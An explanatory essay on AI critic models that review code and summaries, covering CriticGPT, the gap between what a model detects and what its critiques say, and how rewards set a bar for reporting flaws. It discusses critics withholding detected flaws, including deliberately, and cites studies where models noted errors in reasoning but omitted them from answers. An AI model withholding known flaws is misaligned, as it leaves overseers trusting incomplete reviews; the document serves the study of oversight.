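# When AI critics leave out flaws they can detect

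## What an AI critic does and where a flaw can be lost

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a computer program or a summary of an article, and points out its flaws to a human or another system. The work often comes from a language model too, called the author model, which may be the same model as the critic with different instructions. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a critic reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). By October 2025, the same system also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

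A critic can miss a flaw, or it can show signs of having recognised the flaw and still leave it out of its review. In both cases the flaw is missing from the review, so someone who reads only the review can't tell which happened.

### Why people use critics

People cannot check everything that models produce. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a March 2026 product announcement, Anthropic reported that code per engineer had grown 200% in a year. Many pull requests were only skimmed. Before the company introduced its critic, 16% received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. These are the vendor's own figures, and a substantive comment may be wrong. Careful reading is also slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short programs. The contractors took around fifty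 minutes per program and still caught fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than the models did.

The shortage of checking also affects training, because developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if raters do not look closely, a model might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Their proposed remedy depends on bugs being easier to verify than to find. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, a one-line change to a production service looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone, but the problem was obvious once the critic had pointed to the line.

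It is less clear how far the assumption holds. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents a similar assumption as a hypothesis, that in many domains refuting a false statement may be easier than verifying a true one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where a criticism may raise economic questions as hard as the plan itself, so checking the criticism may be no easier than the original task.

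The experiments on easy material are encouraging. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries, and those who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more. Some of the summaries were written by people who had planted a subtle flaw. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that readers spotted the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques. But people took only about ten minutes to judge a summary, so the task was already within their abilities.

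In a test closer to real use, McAleese and colleagues ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first human had rated "flawless" and showed contractors the answers in which it claimed a problem. In 24% of those cases, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without a critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers, but this comparison favors the critic a little because the 24% comes from answers it had already picked out. Critiques did not significantly help contractors decide which of two hard competition programs was correct, apparently because the critics could not spot the bugs either.

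### One bug, four steps

OpenAI trained its critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings of critiques. McAleese and colleagues illustrate how it works with a small security bug. The task comes from an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which asked for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converts the path to an absolute path, then uses `startswith()` to check whether it begins with `/safedir`.

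This function has two flaws. The path `/safedir-old/payroll.csv` also begins with `/safedir`, so the function will open a file in a neighbouring directory. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file, can sit inside `/safedir` and lead anywhere on the disk.

This mistake is easy to make. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, only four of the 33 participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure solution, against four of the 14 without one, and the assistant's code often contained this kind of prefix test. The mistake also appears in shipped software. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's blog post, describes a 2025 tool that gives an AI system access to chosen folders. A user who allowed access to `/mnt/finance/data` also gave the system access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as high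 severity, at 7.3, in its record *CVE-2025-53110* (2025).

CriticGPT caught the flaw. It called the test insecure and wrote, "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommended `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. That function would block similarly named directories but not symlinks, because it compares only the text of the paths. Four things had to go right for CriticGPT's comment to reach a reader.

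The critic first has to detect the flaw, meaning that something in its processing must respond to the prefix test as a defect. If nothing does, the critic has no flaw to report. Anthropic has described what looks like a case of this. A bug in its coding tool got past several human and automated reviews. When engineers later re-ran the automated reviewer on the faulty changes with more of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.6 probably failed to detect it, but because the re-run shows only written findings, we can't quite rule out that the model registered something and left it out.

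The next step is articulation, which means stating the flaw specifically enough for a human to check it. A critic might rate the path function as unsafe but be able to say only that "file handling may have issues", or nothing at all. It might also give the wrong reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gives an example in which a loop stops too early. The reviewing model correctly said that the code failed its requirement and described the symptom, but it blamed missing logic when the bug was a wrong value. A programmer who followed that diagnosis would look for code to add.

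The critic then decides whether to report the flaw, although an instruction or a filter can settle this instead. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns developers that if they tell the model to "be conservative" or to report only severe issues, it may follow the instruction literally and report less. The guide recommends asking for everything and filtering in a separate pass, but that pass can also lose flaws. In the review product that Anthropic documents, several agents search for different kinds of issue, a verification step removes candidates that look like false positives, and the system then merges duplicates and ranks the rest. The verification step could, for example, remove the `startswith()` finding because the test machine has no directory called `/safedir-old`.

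A flaw can be lost last in the wording that the human reads. CriticGPT's full review of the path function also complains that the program opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstates the severity of these other issues. A tired reader could mistake the security hole for another quibble. Understating the hole's severity would be worse. If the comment labels it "minor", a reader whose software displays only serious findings gets an empty review, as if the critic had detected nothing.

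### What counts as detected and what as withheld

To tell these failures apart, we define detection as evidence, independent of the written review, that the critic distinguishes the flawed work from sound work because of the flaw. For example, a researcher could give the critic two copies of the path function, identical except that only one has a correct containment test, and ask how likely each is to be safe. The critic has detected the flaw if it consistently gives the faulty copy a lower probability.

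The words "because of the flaw" matter because a model might correctly judge that a summary is probably flawed without identifying the flaw, and so have nothing to report. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a particular writer's style and associates it with mistakes.

A negative result on one such test is only limited evidence that a model can't detect a flaw. McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators, models that only judge whether someone has tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

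Withholding is leaving a detected flaw out of the review, whatever the cause. A critic withholds a flaw if it cannot put the flaw into words, or if it omits the flaw because it was told to be brief. The withholding rate is the share of detected flaws that the review does not report. Saunders and colleagues write of knowledge that models "cannot or do not articulate". Their measure, the CD gap, is how far a model's ability to tell good answers from bad exceeds its ability to do so through written critiques. It does not distinguish knowledge a model cannot articulate from knowledge it could articulate but does not. Deliberate withholding is the narrower case in which the critic omits a flaw because reporting it would hinder an outcome the critic is pursuing. Whether any critic does this is an empirical question.

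These definitions are hard to apply when a comment is vague, as when the review of the path function says only "path handling could be more robust". McAleese and colleagues had contractors score such cases from 1 (the critique definitely missed the bug) to 7 (it definitely included it), with 4 for "unsure". The withholding rate needs a cutoff, and the sensible one is whether a competent reader could find and confirm the flaw from the comment. Here they probably could not, so if there is separate evidence that the critic detected the flaw, the critic withheld it. The comment alone is poor evidence of detection, since it would fit almost any program that opens files.

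Suppose the review lists the bug as a style remark, such as "consider `commonpath` here, it is more idiomatic". The remark points to the right line and proposes a partial repair, but it leaves out that the function opens forbidden files. A programmer could reasonably ignore it, so I would count the flaw as withheld. If the remark did mention `/safedir-old` but was labelled "minor", I would count the flaw as reported and record the wrong severity as a separate failure.

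A third case involves the intermediate reasoning that many models write before their final answer. If the reasoning names the prefix bug and the review does not, this is usually a plain case of withholding. But some models may list the same concerns (symbolic links, permissions, encoding) for every file function, sound or not, and then the mention doesn't show that the critic detected the bug. The critic may also raise the bug in its reasoning and then dismiss it with a bad argument. If it still tells the faulty copy from the sound one, this is withholding with an innocent cause.

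The most awkward case is a bug that the critic reports in one run and misses in the next. This is common because language models choose their words partly at random. McAleese and colleagues selected for such bugs by asking contractors to insert ones that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though they did not enforce this strictly. One successful run shows that the critic can find the bug, but not that it detected the bug in a run where the review left it out. Comparing rates over many runs helps. If an independent test detects the flaw in nine runs out of ten and the review mentions it in three, chance misses in detection cannot explain most of the difference, and the withholding rate is roughly two thirds, assuming that the critic reports only what it has detected.

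### How much a silent review is worth

Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The size of that mistake would depend on the withholding rate, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

In a hypothetical example, a critic reviews 1,000 programs, of which 300 are flawed. It detects flaws in 90% of the flawed programs, which is 270, and reports 60% of those, which is 162. The other 138 flawed programs get a clean review, meaning one that reports no flaw. The critic detected nothing in 30 of them and withheld what it had detected in 108. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 700 sound programs, so the other 665 get a clean review. A program with a clean review therefore has a 17% chance of being flawed (138 in 803). If the critic had reported everything it detected, the chance would be 4% (30 in 695).

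In general, if *p* is the share of flawed programs, *d* the share of those that the critic detects, *r* the share of detected flaws that it reports and *a* the false-alarm rate on sound programs, then

P(flaw | silent review) = *p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

(This counts every review of a flawed program as silent unless it names the real flaw.)

Fuller reporting might well bring more false alarms. Suppose the share of sound programs wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 20%. The chance of a flaw after a review that reported none would still be only about 5%, but people would have to look into 140 false alarms instead of 35, and they might stop reading the reviews.

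In the formula *d* and *r* appear only as a product, which means that a much weaker critic can produce exactly the same figures:

| Critic | Flawed programs with a silent review | Sound programs with a silent review | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, reports 60% of those | 138 | 665 | 17% |
| Detects 90%, reports all of those | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| Detects 54%, reports all of those | 138 | 665 | 17% |

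Someone with only the finished reviews and a perfect list of the real flaws could not tell the first critic from the third. The third needs to get better at finding bugs, but for the first, even perfect detection would only lower the 17% to 15% if it still reported 60% of what it detected.

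## Measuring the gap between detecting flaws and describing them

To estimate how much a critic withholds, a researcher has to compare its ability to tell flawed work from sound work with its ability to describe the flaws. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure both abilities on the same scale. Their main task was topic-based summarization, in which the model summarizes one aspect of a passage. In one of their examples, a narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself. The question was about the story's setting, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the setting is a video game, since the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve".

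### One model for three jobs

Saunders and colleagues further trained pretrained language models in the style of GPT-3 on examples from contractors. They collected the examples in rounds, and after each round they trained a new model on everything collected so far. Contractors first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages. They then checked the resulting model's summaries, recording whether each had any flaw and, if it did, describing the flaw in words. In the last round they judged whether critiques written by a model were valid and helpful.

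The finished model could write a summary, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique. The team scored each judgement from 0 to 1 by dividing the model's probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In the text the model processed, the judgement came right after the summary and the critique came after the judgement, so one run could produce both the judgement and the critique.

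Joint training matters because if the discriminator and the critic were separate models, a better discriminator might only have learned more about the passages, and its advantage wouldn't show that the critic had left anything out. With a single model, Saunders and colleagues expect that the critic "knows about" any mistake that the author model "knows about".

Sharing the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) makes the same information available for every task, but it does not guarantee that the model uses that information equally well in each one. The training set contained about 31,000 yes/no judgements of summaries and only about 15,000 critiques, which are also harder to produce because the model must get many words right instead of one. Some of the gap may come from this difference in training.

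### Three scores on one scale

The share of correct verdicts and a human rating of critiques are in different units. Saunders and colleagues got around this by using both abilities for the same job, which is choosing between answers. The model writes N answers to a question, a selector picks one of them, and the quality of the picked answers measures the selector. This is best-of-N selection, and the main results use N = 2. It gives three scores:

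- G (generation) is the average quality of a single answer, with no selection.
- D (discrimination) is the quality of the answers that the model's own yes/no score picks as least likely to be flawed.
- C (critique) is the quality of the answers that critiques pick. The model writes a critique of each answer, a human judges how severe the problem is, and the answer with the milder critique wins. An invalid critique counts as the mildest of all.

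The CD gap is D minus C.

Both answers respond to the same question, so a discriminator can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard. The method also allows fairer comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models write flawed answers less often and plain accuracy would depend on the share of answers that are flawed.

One measure of quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. G is then 50% by construction. Even a perfect selector cannot reach 100%. Suppose it picks the best of N answers, and we then draw the comparison answer at random from the same N. One time in N we draw the selected answer itself, which is a tie. The rest of the time the selected answer wins. So the highest possible win rate is

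(1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N = 1 − 1/(2N),

which is 75% for N = 2. Real ties between equally good answers lower it further.

When answers are either right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + *s* − *g*)/2, where *g* is the accuracy of unselected answers and *s* is the accuracy of selected ones. In an invented example, the model answers correctly 50% of the time, selecting by its yes/no score raises this to 65%, and selecting by its critiques raises it to 58%. The win rates are then 50% for G, 57.5% for D and 54% for C, so the CD gap is 3.5 points.

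That is larger than it sounds, because selection can only help when one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the answers are right or wrong independently, this happens in half of all pairs. Another quarter of the pairs contain two right answers, so any method of choosing gets 25 points of accuracy from them. The discriminator's remaining 40 points come from the 50% of pairs that are mixed, which means it chooses correctly in 80% of them, compared with 66% when the critiques are used to choose.

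| Selector | Accuracy of selected answers | Win rate | Correct choice in mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (G) | 50% | 50% | 50%, by chance |
| Critiques (C) | 58% | 54% | 66% |
| Yes/no score (D) | 65% | 57.5% | 80% |
| Perfect | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

In this example, a 3.5-point gap in the win rate corresponds to a 14-point gap in the cases where the choice matters. Even a small CD gap can therefore mean a substantial difference between what a model distinguishes and what its critiques convey.

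### Positive gaps and negative gaps

Summaries have no answer key, so Saunders and colleagues also trained models on four synthetic tasks where a program can check both the answers and the critiques. One is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. Another uses RACE, a collection of multiple-choice questions about short texts.

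| Task | What a valid critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A flaw that a human accepts as real | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that the assignment does not satisfy | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetizing a list | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Negative |

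(The main list of results leaves out alphabetizing, but a later discussion in the same paper groups it with the negative gaps.)

Saunders and colleagues tested five models of different capability. On summarization, the gap stayed about the same across them. On most of the synthetic tasks it may have shrunk as the models improved, but on RACE it grew. They conclude that gaps depend on the task and that it is unclear whether anyone can close them in general. They expect gaps to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

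Humans rated the larger models' critiques as helpful more often, but the gap stayed constant because the discriminators improved as well. It would close only if critiques improved faster than discriminators, and there was no particular reason to expect that. The constant gap still matters for oversight because developers cannot count on larger models to close it. OpenAI called reducing the gap "an important priority".

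The summarization result also depends on human ratings, and the raters missed many flaws. Contractors working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries, while those who saw critiques found flaws in 78%. Suppose a summary leaves out an important event and the person rating its quality doesn't notice. A critique that correctly reports the omission makes C reject a summary that the rater thinks is fine, which lowers C's score. D was trained on the contractors' verdicts, so it may miss the same omission and avoid that penalty. Part of the positive gap could therefore come from raters overlooking flaws that the critiques report. Saunders and colleagues do not separate out this effect, though they warn that the measurements are especially doubtful if labelers miss flaws in systematic ways.

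### How critiques can beat the discriminator

A negative gap is surprising at first, because it seems that a model must notice an error before it can name it. Saunders and colleagues favour the explanation that outside checking helps raise C, since a human or a program checks every critique before it counts and nobody checks the yes/no score.

The addition task shows how much this helps. The model has to criticise both answers, even if one of them is correct. Its critique of the correct answer is necessarily false, and the checking program throws it out, so false alarms cost the critic nothing. In a mixed pair, C makes the right choice whenever the critique of the wrong answer names a real error. If that critique fails too, neither counts and the choice is a coin toss. When the critic names a real error in a share *r* of wrong answers, C therefore chooses correctly in

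*r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2

of the mixed pairs. To match a discriminator that chooses correctly 80% of the time, it needs to name the error in only 60% of the wrong answers. Guessing can also pay off. If a RACE answer covers two four-option questions and gets one of them wrong, a random accusation with a random correction is valid one time in six.

Saunders and colleagues suspect that C would fall below D on these tasks without the checker, but they did not test this. They also suggest that writing a critique may help a model work out whether the answer is wrong, as writing out intermediate steps helps with arithmetic.

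Because the checker favours C, a negative gap does not prove that a critic reports everything it detects. A gap of zero does not prove it either, because the CD gap compares two averages, and critiques can omit some flaws the discriminator detects while naming others it misses. McAleese and colleagues, as described above, found critics catching bugs in cases where the discriminator was confidently wrong. If the discriminator detects flaws in 70 of 100 flawed answers and the critiques name flaws in 70, but only 55 answers are in both groups, the averages are equal even though the critiques left out 15 of the 70 detected flaws, a withholding rate of 21%. To find that rate, a researcher has to match verdicts and critiques case by case, and a win rate discards that information.

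### More critiques, and a model as the judge

A single critique is a small sample of what a model can say, so Saunders and colleagues gave the critic more chances on the summarization task. In one variant, the model wrote eight critiques of each answer, and the human saw only the one the model scored as most helpful. This worked better than showing a single unselected critique. Showing the human all eight and going by the most severe valid problem worked even better, but critiques still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

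So part of the original gap came from sampling. Randomly chosen outputs of the largest model suggest how this happens. For a summary about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, the yes/no score was 0.51, about even. The model then produced five distinct critiques, but all of them were about the spelling of "principals", so they missed any other flaws the summary may have had. Two of them also proposed a wrong correction.

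Another summary, about a city's measures against the coronavirus, scored 0.88. One critique caught a factual error by pointing out that the article did not claim a Navy ship was moving people away from virus hotspots. The model gave this critique a helpfulness score of 0.78, lower than the 0.89 it gave a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant. A procedure that showed the human only the top-scoring critique would have left out the factual error, even though the model had described it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the helpfulness score may favour nitpicks over severe problems.

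They also removed the human and used the helpfulness score to choose between answers. A single critique judged this way did about as well as one judged by a human. Choosing the best of eight critiques brought no clear further gain, though these results were noisy. In a related test of debate, such scores never matched the plain yes/no score. If critiques of summaries were useful mainly because a human checked them, removing the human should have hurt results more. The checker may matter most on the synthetic tasks, where it is never wrong.

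### Does a gap show withholding?

The CD gap alone cannot distinguish a model that is unable to describe a flaw from one that chooses not to, but the setup makes it hard to interpret the result as a choice.

The team filled in the "Yes" verdict, so the model had to write a critique of every answer, including perfect ones. Contractors had instructions to limit each critique to one problem, and a model that imitated them would do the same. If it detected a serious flaw and a trivial one, it would describe only one of them, and nothing in the procedure ensured that it chose the serious one.

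The training gave the models no evident reason to conceal anything, either. They learned by imitating the contractors, and no reward depended on what a reader did after seeing a critique. But imitation can also cause omissions. If contractors rarely mentioned a certain kind of error, a model would learn to rarely mention it, even if the error affected its verdicts. Saunders and colleagues say their model is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

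It is also unclear whether the discriminator was responding to the flaws. It might instead have responded to a careless labeler's style, the cue mentioned earlier. A model wrote both answers in the gap measurements, so this cue would work only if the model had picked up different labelers' styles and switched between them. That is possible because the model learned from all the labelers.

The positive gap on 3-SAT is harder to explain this way, because no labeler wrote the examples and a program determines exactly which answers are right. A flawed answer always has a specific failing clause, which the critic needs only to copy out. Still, a discriminator might learn which formulas or patterns of values usually go with mistakes, and so get some information about whether an answer is wrong without locating a failing clause to report.

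People who discussed the paper online when it appeared disagreed about how worrying this is. Some thought the model was keeping knowledge from its supervisors. Others replied that humans also sense that something is wrong before they can say what, and that a model in this position doesn't yet have an explanation to hide. Saunders and colleagues similarly note that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why a photo of a cat does not show a dog.

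Another objection in that discussion was that the team had not tried very hard to get the model to describe the flaws. Better prompts, more samples or a request to explain the error step by step might close the gap. On this view, a gap is interesting only if it remains after all of these have been tried, since a failure to produce a critique never proves that the model lacks the knowledge. This seems right, though the eight-critique variants answer a small part of the objection, because more samples helped but did not seem to be enough. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning could have made a larger difference, but they might have improved the discriminator too.

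In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, treats the gap as perhaps the closest available measure of how well researchers can get a model to reveal what it knows. A large gap would imply that models know of flaws that they "aren't telling us when we ask nicely". But he found the measured gap "surprisingly small", and he and his colleagues had since struggled to produce a clean example of one on toy tasks or on a set of programs made for the purpose. He asks why, if the problem is large, it is so hard to demonstrate, though he finds it worrying that the gap doesn't shrink with model size.

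The failed attempts are some evidence, but Leike gives no figures for them, and a small win-rate gap can conceal a larger difference, as the example above showed. He also argues that it would be very difficult for a model to hide relevant knowledge from this test, because developers train the discriminator directly on the right verdicts, and this training should find any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that predicts them. If that is correct, D is a good estimate of what a model can detect. But the training should also find simple patterns that predict the verdicts and have nothing to do with a particular flaw.

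A model might have a reliable hunch that it cannot back up. Leike discusses the reverse of the critic's problem, in which an author model writes code that relies on its "intuition" that some number is prime. A critic could point out that the code comes with no evidence that the number is prime, and people could then reject it. They would sometimes reject good code, but they would not have to trust an unexplained judgement. This works when the author has to justify a claim. It helps less with an ordinary bug, where the code looks complete and only the critic's verdict suggests that something is wrong.

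The CD gap is evidence that some information affects a model's verdict but does not appear in its critique. When that information concerns a specific flaw, leaving it out counts as withholding in the broad sense, though the gap is not evidence that the withholding is deliberate.

### Closer measurements on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison of G, D and C on current models. Several newer studies cover parts of it.

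*The Self-Verification Cliff* covers the first half, generation against discrimination, on 86 competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer among eight samples on 54.7% of the problems, but it selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Selection therefore recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single sample, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. The stronger generator had the larger absolute gap between the share of problems where it produced a correct answer and the share where it selected one, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The study's headline figures measure selection, not written critiques, so they do not show what a critic would have reported.

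Critique benchmarks have sometimes measured discrimination by mistake. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for rating a critique as high quality whenever its verdict on the solution was correct. A critic that rejected a wrong solution for an absurd reason would still be rated highly. This rule makes the measured CD gap zero by definition, because it scores critiques only on discrimination.

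*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its language-model judges check answers that may cite a document that a newer one has replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names the document and gives replacement as the reason. A judge that calls the same citation a content error has detected a problem without identifying it. The study also counts replies with no finding separately from badly explained findings, which a yes/no score would group together.

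The recent work closest to the 2022 measurement is in hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models a specification and one module of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of the 114 designs had a correct module and a buggy one, which the models never saw together. The models had to return a verdict and a short reason. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Two of the twelve, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether each reason matched the actual defect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also one of the twelve, settled disagreements, and a human checked every reason labelled false. Across 1,309 buggy modules correctly flagged, 94% of the reasons named the real defect. That figure may be slightly too high, because both judges rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 9 points.

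When strong models reject a small module that has a flaw, their explanations usually seem to identify the flaw. In one exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they wrongly identified valid syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset.

Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, so it would probably have rejected many of the buggy ones whether or not they contained a bug. The 33-point CD gap therefore probably overstates the model's unarticulated knowledge. Mahmud concludes that weaker reviewers often reach correct verdicts because they reject so much code.

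The audit covers only modules that a reviewer had already called buggy, so it cannot distinguish a model that recognised a bug and still answered "correct" from one that saw no problem. Both would be counted as missing the bug. Most of the models missed few bugs, so this could not have happened often on these tasks. The reviewers were also asked a direct question about a single short module, which makes an omission less likely than in an open-ended review of a large change.

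Mahmud also found something like a negative gap. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and then reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct, then wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR." It had described in its explanation a bug that it missed in its verdict. When the model had to give its reason before its verdict, it got all 15 right.

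To see why, Mahmud took three models that had gained from the change and tested the order of the reason and verdict separately from the instruction to reason. Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, but asking for step-by-step analysis after the verdict did not help. This supports the 2022 suggestion that writing a critique can help a model decide whether there is a flaw.

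Many current models reason at length before they answer, which also complicates any attempt to repeat the original measurement. Saunders and colleagues had their discriminator give a one-word verdict before it wrote anything about the answer. They briefly tried other orders on RACE and found little difference, but their models were far weaker than current ones. A model that reasons first may have already drafted a critique by the time it gives its verdict, in which case D minus C no longer compares an immediate judgment with a written explanation.

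A small gap can also mean that detection is poor, because a critic can't leave out a flaw it never detected. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had models grade mathematical solutions with a correct final answer but broken reasoning, such as a missing step or steps in a scrambled order. The nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they often gave the broken solutions full marks. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of them as flawed, and GPT-5 recognised 51.6%. The models did worse at judging solutions than at producing them, whereas Saunders and colleagues had expected that for many tasks it would be easier to spot a bad answer than to write a good one.

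Some of the graders' reasoning falls between detecting a flaw and missing it. Sun and colleagues describe a solution that simply asserts that the answer must be 20 and supports this with invented principles. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the principles were unnecessary, credited the student with an equation the student never wrote, and awarded full marks. The model registered something odd about the solution but did not treat it as a flaw. Tests of the internal activity of smaller, open models suggest that they often fail to represent such solutions as invalid. Not every passing remark should count as a detection.

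Other experiments do find that models detect flaws without reporting them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' own reasoning and found that the models sometimes still reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on recommendation requests with faulty premises, seven models left the problem out of their final answers in 26.9% of the cases where they had detected it in their reasoning.

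## How rewards and instructions set the bar for reporting

Reporting a possible flaw may prevent a failure if the flaw is real, but a false alarm wastes the reader's time and makes them trust the next comment a little less. An AI critic may therefore leave out a flaw because its confidence was too low. The confidence required depends on the critic's training rewards and its instructions.

### When a report is worth making

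Suppose a correct report earns the critic a reward of *b*, a false alarm costs it *c*, and silence earns nothing. If the critic thinks the flaw is real with probability *q*, a report earns on average

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*,

which is more than zero only if

*q* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the bar for reporting, which is 75% when *b* = 1 and *c* = 3. Reporting a suspected bug with 70% confidence would earn the critic 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so it does better by not reporting it. Yet if the critic's confidence is accurate, seven out of ten such suspected bugs are real.

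A model can learn this rule through reinforcement learning without anyone programming it. Training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, so it gradually discourages comments that lose points on average. Leaving out a flaw for this reason still counts as withholding if the critic rates a repaired copy of the work as clearly safer.

A reward can also penalize missed flaws. A penalty of *m* lowers the bar to *c*/(*b* + *c* + *m*). But someone has to know about a flaw to penalize the critic for missing it.

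Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code reviewer, also subtract the value of the time a person spends checking a comment in their formula for its usefulness. If that time is worth *v*, the bar rises to (*c* + *v*)/(*b* + *c*). Checking takes time even when the comment is right, which is why they think a correct comment can have negative value. For example, if fixing a typo in someone's private research notebook is worth less than the time it takes to read about it, *v* is larger than *b* and the bar is above 100%.

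| Reward (invented values) | Bar for reporting |
|---|---|
| Correct report earns 1, false alarm costs 3 | 75% |
| The same, and a missed flaw costs 2 | 50% |
| Correct report earns 1, false alarm costs 3, checking costs 0.2 | 80% |
| Severe flaw: correct report earns 10, false alarm costs 3 | 23% |

A small change in the bar can change whether many flaws get reported. For example, a critic might have 80 suspicions, half of them held at 95% confidence and half at 70%. If its confidence is accurate, 38 of the first group and 28 of the second are real, 66 in all. With a bar of 75%, it reports only the first group, so its precision is 95% but it withholds 42% of the real flaws. With a bar of 65%, it reports everything and its precision is still about 83%.

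### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Nobody chose values for *b* and *c* when OpenAI trained CriticGPT. The reward came from people's opinions of whole critiques.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor who altered a program then compared four critiques of it, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own description. Contractors scored whether each critique named the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or made-up problems. They also scored each critique overall relative to the others, and were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

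The team then trained a reward model on the overall rankings to predict how people would rate a critique. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors giving the overall score therefore had to decide how much a missed bug matters compared with a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains no errors but raises only two quibbles. A contractor who prefers the second is in effect treating the false claim as worse than the missed bug, and the reward model will learn that preference.

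Inserting the bugs partly solved the problem of penalizing omissions, because the contractor knew what was wrong with the program and could mark down any critique that left it out. McAleese and colleagues point out that with unaltered code, contractors may struggle to spot important issues that a critique misses. Critics trained without the altered programs did much worse in automated tests. The team suspects this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, which made the reward model worse.

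Contractors preferred critiques from the finished CriticGPT to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural errors, which are mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's by almost the same margin. OpenAI attributed the win over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer invented problems, so a critic can win such comparisons partly by leaving things out.

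That makes preference a poor measure of withholding. The test on "flawless" training answers, described earlier, has a similar limit, because contractors did not review the answers in which the critic flagged nothing.

### The more conservative critic

The version of CriticGPT that used only reinforcement learning, without the search procedure OpenAI added later, was more conservative than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues found that on natural errors, its critiques had much higher precision but could be less comprehensive. A model trained specifically to find problems could thus leave out more of the serious ones than a general-purpose model simply asked for a critique.

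They offer two explanations. Training may have made the critic trade recall for precision, as we would expect if it set a bar for reporting flaws. Or CriticGPT may have been a weaker model, because it had received less training than the production version of ChatGPT.

To separate the two, they trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training duration and settings closer to CriticGPT's. The reinforcement-learning-only critic had higher precision and recall on natural errors than this model. So the critic's lower coverage compared with production ChatGPT may come largely from less training. The result doesn't show that critic training made a model stop reporting bugs it would otherwise have reported.

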